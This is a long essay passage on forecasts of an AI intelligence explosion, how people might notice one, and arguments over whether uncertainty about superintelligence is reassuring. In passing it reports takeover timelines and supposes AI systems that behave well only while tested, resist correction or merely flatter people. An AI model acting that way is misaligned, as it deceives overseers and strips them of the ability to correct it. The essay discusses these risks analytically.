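Five days after METR's report, the *AI 2027* team brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI systems will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

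The 2027 forecast comes from several methods. Extending the recent trend in the systems' research ability gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. These methods mostly use the same company's data from the same year, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

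The team's full model gives February 2027 when limited to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. But three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either something unlikely had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong. If the model was wrong, the few simulations that happened to match may not be a good guide either. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible faults in the model but could not settle on an explanation.

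Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it is only a serious possibility. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. By Mowshowitz's account, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

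Other companies describe something similar to what METR found at Anthropic, though the evidence is thinner. In October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI ...", where RSI means recursive self-improvement. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, quotes the remark and also says that OpenAI has rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement. Neither claim includes a measurement of how much research has sped up.

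### Whether people would notice

Experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop interpreted the same facts differently. Some thought AI systems that write code for AI companies looked like the start of the loop that Good described. Others compared them to spreadsheets, which replaced paper without taking over accountancy. CSET concluded that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

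AI researchers disagree too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to go from assistants to independent developers, but they disagreed about what would follow. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. One company scientist, echoing Vinge, called the singularity an event horizon and said, "I just, like, can't see what it looks like".

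The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased systems that professors don't, but they work among colleagues who believe in what they are building.

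Secrecy may be a greater obstacle to noticing the transition than a lack of concepts. According to Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to reserve the most capable systems for internal use increasingly often. But of the 20 who gave a clear answer about systems able to speed up AI research, only half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. The reasons they gave for keeping systems internal were mostly commercial. A company that sells such a system helps its competitors and uses up computing power that could have gone into its own research.

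METR's work at Anthropic suggests that they were right to worry. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

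Forecasters revised their dates within a week of METR's publication. Within two weeks, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Unlike the fishermen in the story of the invisible ships, these people already had the concept of an intelligence explosion and were watching for one. Until METR published, they lacked access to the evidence.

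People can also get used to rapid change as it happens. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in October 2025 that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates. They thought this made it hard to judge how fast AI was improving. Written forecasts help because they record what people once considered surprising.

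### What would count for each side

Some observations would help to tell an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress with better tools:

| What to observe | Evidence for an explosion | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress in each half-year | It keeps rising without faster growth in computing power | It rises once and then levels off or falls |
| Comparison between developers | Those that use AI most in their research pull ahead | The speed-up disappears when evaluators include everyone |
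| Real work inside companies | AI systems manage longer and longer messy tasks | Only benchmark results improve |
| Research teams without the newest AI | They fall far behind teams that have it | They keep up |
| The choice of research ideas | AI systems find important ideas without human help | People still supply nearly all of them |

Comparing teams would give the best evidence about causes. A company could randomly choose which teams get its newest system first and measure how much more they achieve, as METR did with programmers and their tasks. This would slow the company's progress somewhat, and competing companies have little reason to accept the delay voluntarily. The experiment would also measure only what AI adds today, so the company would have to repeat it to find out whether the effect was growing.

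None of these results would force everyone to agree. After every advance, people who expect an obstacle or an explosion can say that it is still to come. Each side could guard against this by naming a date and a result in advance. Lifland and colleagues have done so for 2027, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, and no superhuman AI researcher appears, it will be hard to say whether the forecast was wrong.

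## What follows from not knowing the outcome

Anyone who calls the future unknowable, as Vinge did, cannot also say that it will probably be bad or that the risk of disaster is too small to worry about.

### Whether ignorance is reassuring

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2023 essay, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, that "we should take the plunge" even though we can't know the outcome. He pointed out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and thought it was good on balance that people went ahead with fire. He treated extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also warned that people can talk themselves into pessimism, because destroying things is easier than creating them, and so a disaster is easier to describe than a society that works.

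Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want to do, such as trade, study people, settle on Venus or kill everyone. This doesn't make the chance that they kill everyone 1%, because the items need not be equally likely. If it did, anyone could make the chance as low as they liked by adding harmless items to the list.

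People cannot work out the odds from history either. Alexander notes that none of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species of human ancestor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. His account of human evolution is very rough, but he is right that someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.

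The lack of a detailed, convincing disaster scenario is only weak evidence of safety. Cowen may be right that stories of ruin come too easily, but *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes why convincing ones are hard to produce. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, then finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who thinks of a workable method has good reason not to publish it.

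### Why even odds are arbitrary

Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This seems to make a good singularity and a bad one equally likely. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), discusses the general principle, which is to give possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. She imagines someone about to take a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are listed as "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of 1/2. If they are listed as ten different colours, red gets 1/10, although nothing about the shelf has changed.

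The same happens with "good" and "bad". Adding "mixed" to the list lowers the probability of a good outcome from 1/2 to 1/3. Instead dividing "bad" into extinction, dictatorship and a gradual loss of influence lowers it to 1/4. One of these figures might be close to the truth, but someone who doesn't know the outcome has no reason to prefer one list to another.

Greaves still accepts the principle in some cases. She thinks it works for a coin about which someone knows nothing relevant, because the two sides are alike in every way that matters. But good and bad singularities differ in many ways, and people already know something about what might cause each.

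### Whether the end is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that much about AI is hard to foresee, including when superintelligence will arrive. But their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) treats the result of building it soon as an "easy call". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think people would lose control of it by default.

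The book's introduction compares this forecast to predicting that a lottery ticket will lose or that an ice cube will melt in hot water. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that "we know where almost all paths lead", a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. A ticket in Britain's main lottery has about a 1 in 45 million chance of winning the jackpot, however its owner picks the numbers. The book's website adds the example of a chess program whose victory is easier to predict than its moves.

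The futurist David Wood gives another example of an unpredictable process with a predictable end. A terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can say when the bomb will explode, but everyone knows the explosion will be devastating. The symmetry objection therefore fails against someone who says only the path is unknowable.

In each of these examples, though, people know a good deal about how likely each path is. Every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, and almost every arrangement that hot water's molecules could reach is liquid. To make a similar forecast about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares need reason to think that nearly all the systems people might actually build would be deadly. Their critics say they have none. According to an encyclopedia article on the book, Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that they "fail to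 make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims".

Training also differs from a lottery because developers do not choose at random, just as engineers do not when they design a bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and that a machine may behave well only while people are testing it. That worry is serious, but it is about how training works, so counting the possible paths does not settle it.

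In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Lauro Langosco traces the dispute to what people expect to happen when something goes wrong. Modern aviation is safe by default because a crash usually takes several failures at once. A new computer program, however, usually fails the first time its author runs it, and fixing one mistake still leaves others. A security engineer who doesn't understand her company's system has reason to worry about it. If building superintelligence is like writing a new program, being unsure how it works is likewise a reason for pessimism.

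A commenter on Langosco's post replied that failure is the default only if an accident produces a superintelligence with a random and probably unfriendly goal, which sceptics dispute. Langosco agreed that the post alone should not convince a sceptic that the risk is high.

Langosco also describes someone whose detailed reasoning gives a 99% chance of disaster, and who lowers this to 90% because the reasoning might be wrong. Suppose she thinks it has an even chance of being right. To end up at 90%, she must still believe that disaster is 81% likely if it is wrong, since

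0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.90.

If she put the chance of disaster at only 10% in the case where her argument fails, her overall estimate would be about 55%. Much of her confidence therefore comes from what she expects in that case. Langosco answers that most technical surprises would make things worse, though regulation or unexpectedly good safety research could help.

### Whether good futures are a small target

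A good future may need many things at once, and if so, there is reason to expect most paths to end badly. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues this by imagining minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might replay its favourite experience forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything, so an illusion would satisfy it. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them.

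Yudkowsky argues that most minds would explore only as long as it was useful, then keep repeating the best thing they had found. An intelligent mind has to try new things to find good ones, but it need not dislike repetition. People enjoy novelty for its own sake because of how evolution happened to build them. He concludes that a future without a "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth.

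Suppose a good future needs ten independent features, such as freedom, friendship and variety. If each has a 50% probability of arising by chance, the probability of getting all ten is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. If designers can secure each with 99% probability, the probability of getting all ten is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

| Chance of each feature | All ten, if independent | All ten, if they always occur together | At least eight, if independent |
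|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

The number of possible goals is the same in every row, so the conclusion depends on how people select a machine's goals and how reliably they do it. Yudkowsky's claim allows for a good outcome if machines inherit human values, but what language models inherit from human writing may not be detailed or reliable enough for that.

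The features may also depend on one another. A machine that learned to want what people would approve of after careful thought might supply all ten, while one that learned only to flatter people might supply none. Features can also conflict, as freedom and safety sometimes do, making it harder to get all ten. If each feature has a 50% chance, the chance of getting all ten could be anywhere from zero to 50%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance of getting all ten is at least 90%, because ten 1% chances of failure add up to at most 10%. The assumption of independence therefore matters far more to the pessimistic figure than to the optimistic one.

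The features may not all be essential, either. Yudkowsky himself writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", though he says more than one possible blow would. If any eight of the ten features were enough, chance alone would succeed 5.5% of the time, about 56 times as often as when all ten are needed.

*On the fragility of values*, a forum discussion, considers a machine that pursues human values together with some unrelated goal. If the unrelated goal can add only a little to the machine's total score, the machine will sacrifice only a little human value for it, and the world will still be good. On this view, values are fragile mainly when people try to define them. A commenter adds that a system can produce a lot of something without aiming at it, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide. Good things might be by-products too, but people could not rely on them if the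 machine found a more efficient method that did not produce them.

### When unknown effects cancel

Every choice has countless effects that nobody can foresee. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But refusing to help could also lead to a dictator, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so.

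The actual effects of the two choices almost certainly will not cancel. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. But nobody can predict the direction, so the *expected* total is zero. The helper can therefore ignore these effects and base her decision on what she can foresee, that the old lady will get across safely.

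Greaves thinks this reasoning fails when people have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it also affects the size of the population, perhaps for generations. There are serious arguments both that this effect on population is good and that it is bad. The arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equal.

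Most of the important choices about superintelligence resemble the mosquito net case. Delaying a powerful system by a year gives safety researchers more time, but it may also let a less careful company build one first. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Greaves considers letting people use a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't single one out. Suppose a delay is better according to some of these probabilities and worse according to others. A liberal rule permits either delaying or going ahead, since neither is worse on every probability in the set. A restrictive rule permits neither, since each is worse on at least one. Greaves finds it more promising to say there is no settled fact about which choice is permissible, because this would explain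 why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But she points out that most people manage to choose a job and decide whether to have children, even though those decisions have the same structure.

Others think a set of probabilities is unnecessary. A commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion of Mogensen's paper, argues that even someone with a very wide range of estimates can act on their average.

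### Choosing without reliable odds

An average can hide information that matters to a decision. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that low-risk worlds are more likely than people had believed once uncertainty is treated formally. Suppose a disaster requires two separate things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But there is a one in four chance that the true risk is 1%, a one in two chance that it is 9%, and a one in four chance that it is 81%.

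This example assigns life without superintelligence a value of 0, a good transition 100 and a disaster −400. These values are arbitrary, but they show how the main decision rules differ. The table gives the expected value of each choice, before subtracting any losses from waiting.

| Choice | If the risk is 1% | If it is 9% | If it is 81% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 95 | 55 | −305 | −25 |
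| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out the risk, then decide | 95 | 55 | 0 | 51 |

Someone who maximises expected value should find out the risk first if waiting lowers expected value by less than 51. That threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a disaster counted as −100, building now would be worth 50 and finding out first about 66, so a loss of more than about 16 from waiting would justify building now.

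Someone who wants only to avoid the worst case should never build superintelligence, because both of the other choices leave some chance of disaster. This rule can be applied without knowing any probabilities, but it would forbid building even if the risk were one in a billion. It also gives no guidance if people might die out without superintelligence, for example in an engineered pandemic, because every choice then has the same worst case.

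Waiting to build a superintelligence usually makes it easier to change course later. People who wait a year can normally still build one, but they can't go back once they have built one that resists correction. This is a reason for caution even if nobody knows whether a good outcome is likely. However, waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime and can still choose afterwards. A rival might build one first, or an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide delay might refuse to give up its power.

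Delay also costs lives if superintelligence would be good. About 60 million people die each year. If a good superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would cost up to 30 million lives, while extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

30 million / 8.2 billion,

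or about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower this threshold much further. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, expects far more than this from an extra year or two of research. But if the delay let a reckless developer take the lead, it could *raise* the risk by more than 0.4 points. The main disagreement is therefore about whether a particular delay would make people safer, and much less about how to value the benefits they would have to wait for.

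A series of short delays would let people reconsider as they learned more. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, von Neumann wrote that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. Developers could pause for three months, test their systems, and then decide whether to continue. But they would need to recognise the last point at which they could still stop, and they might do so only after passing it.
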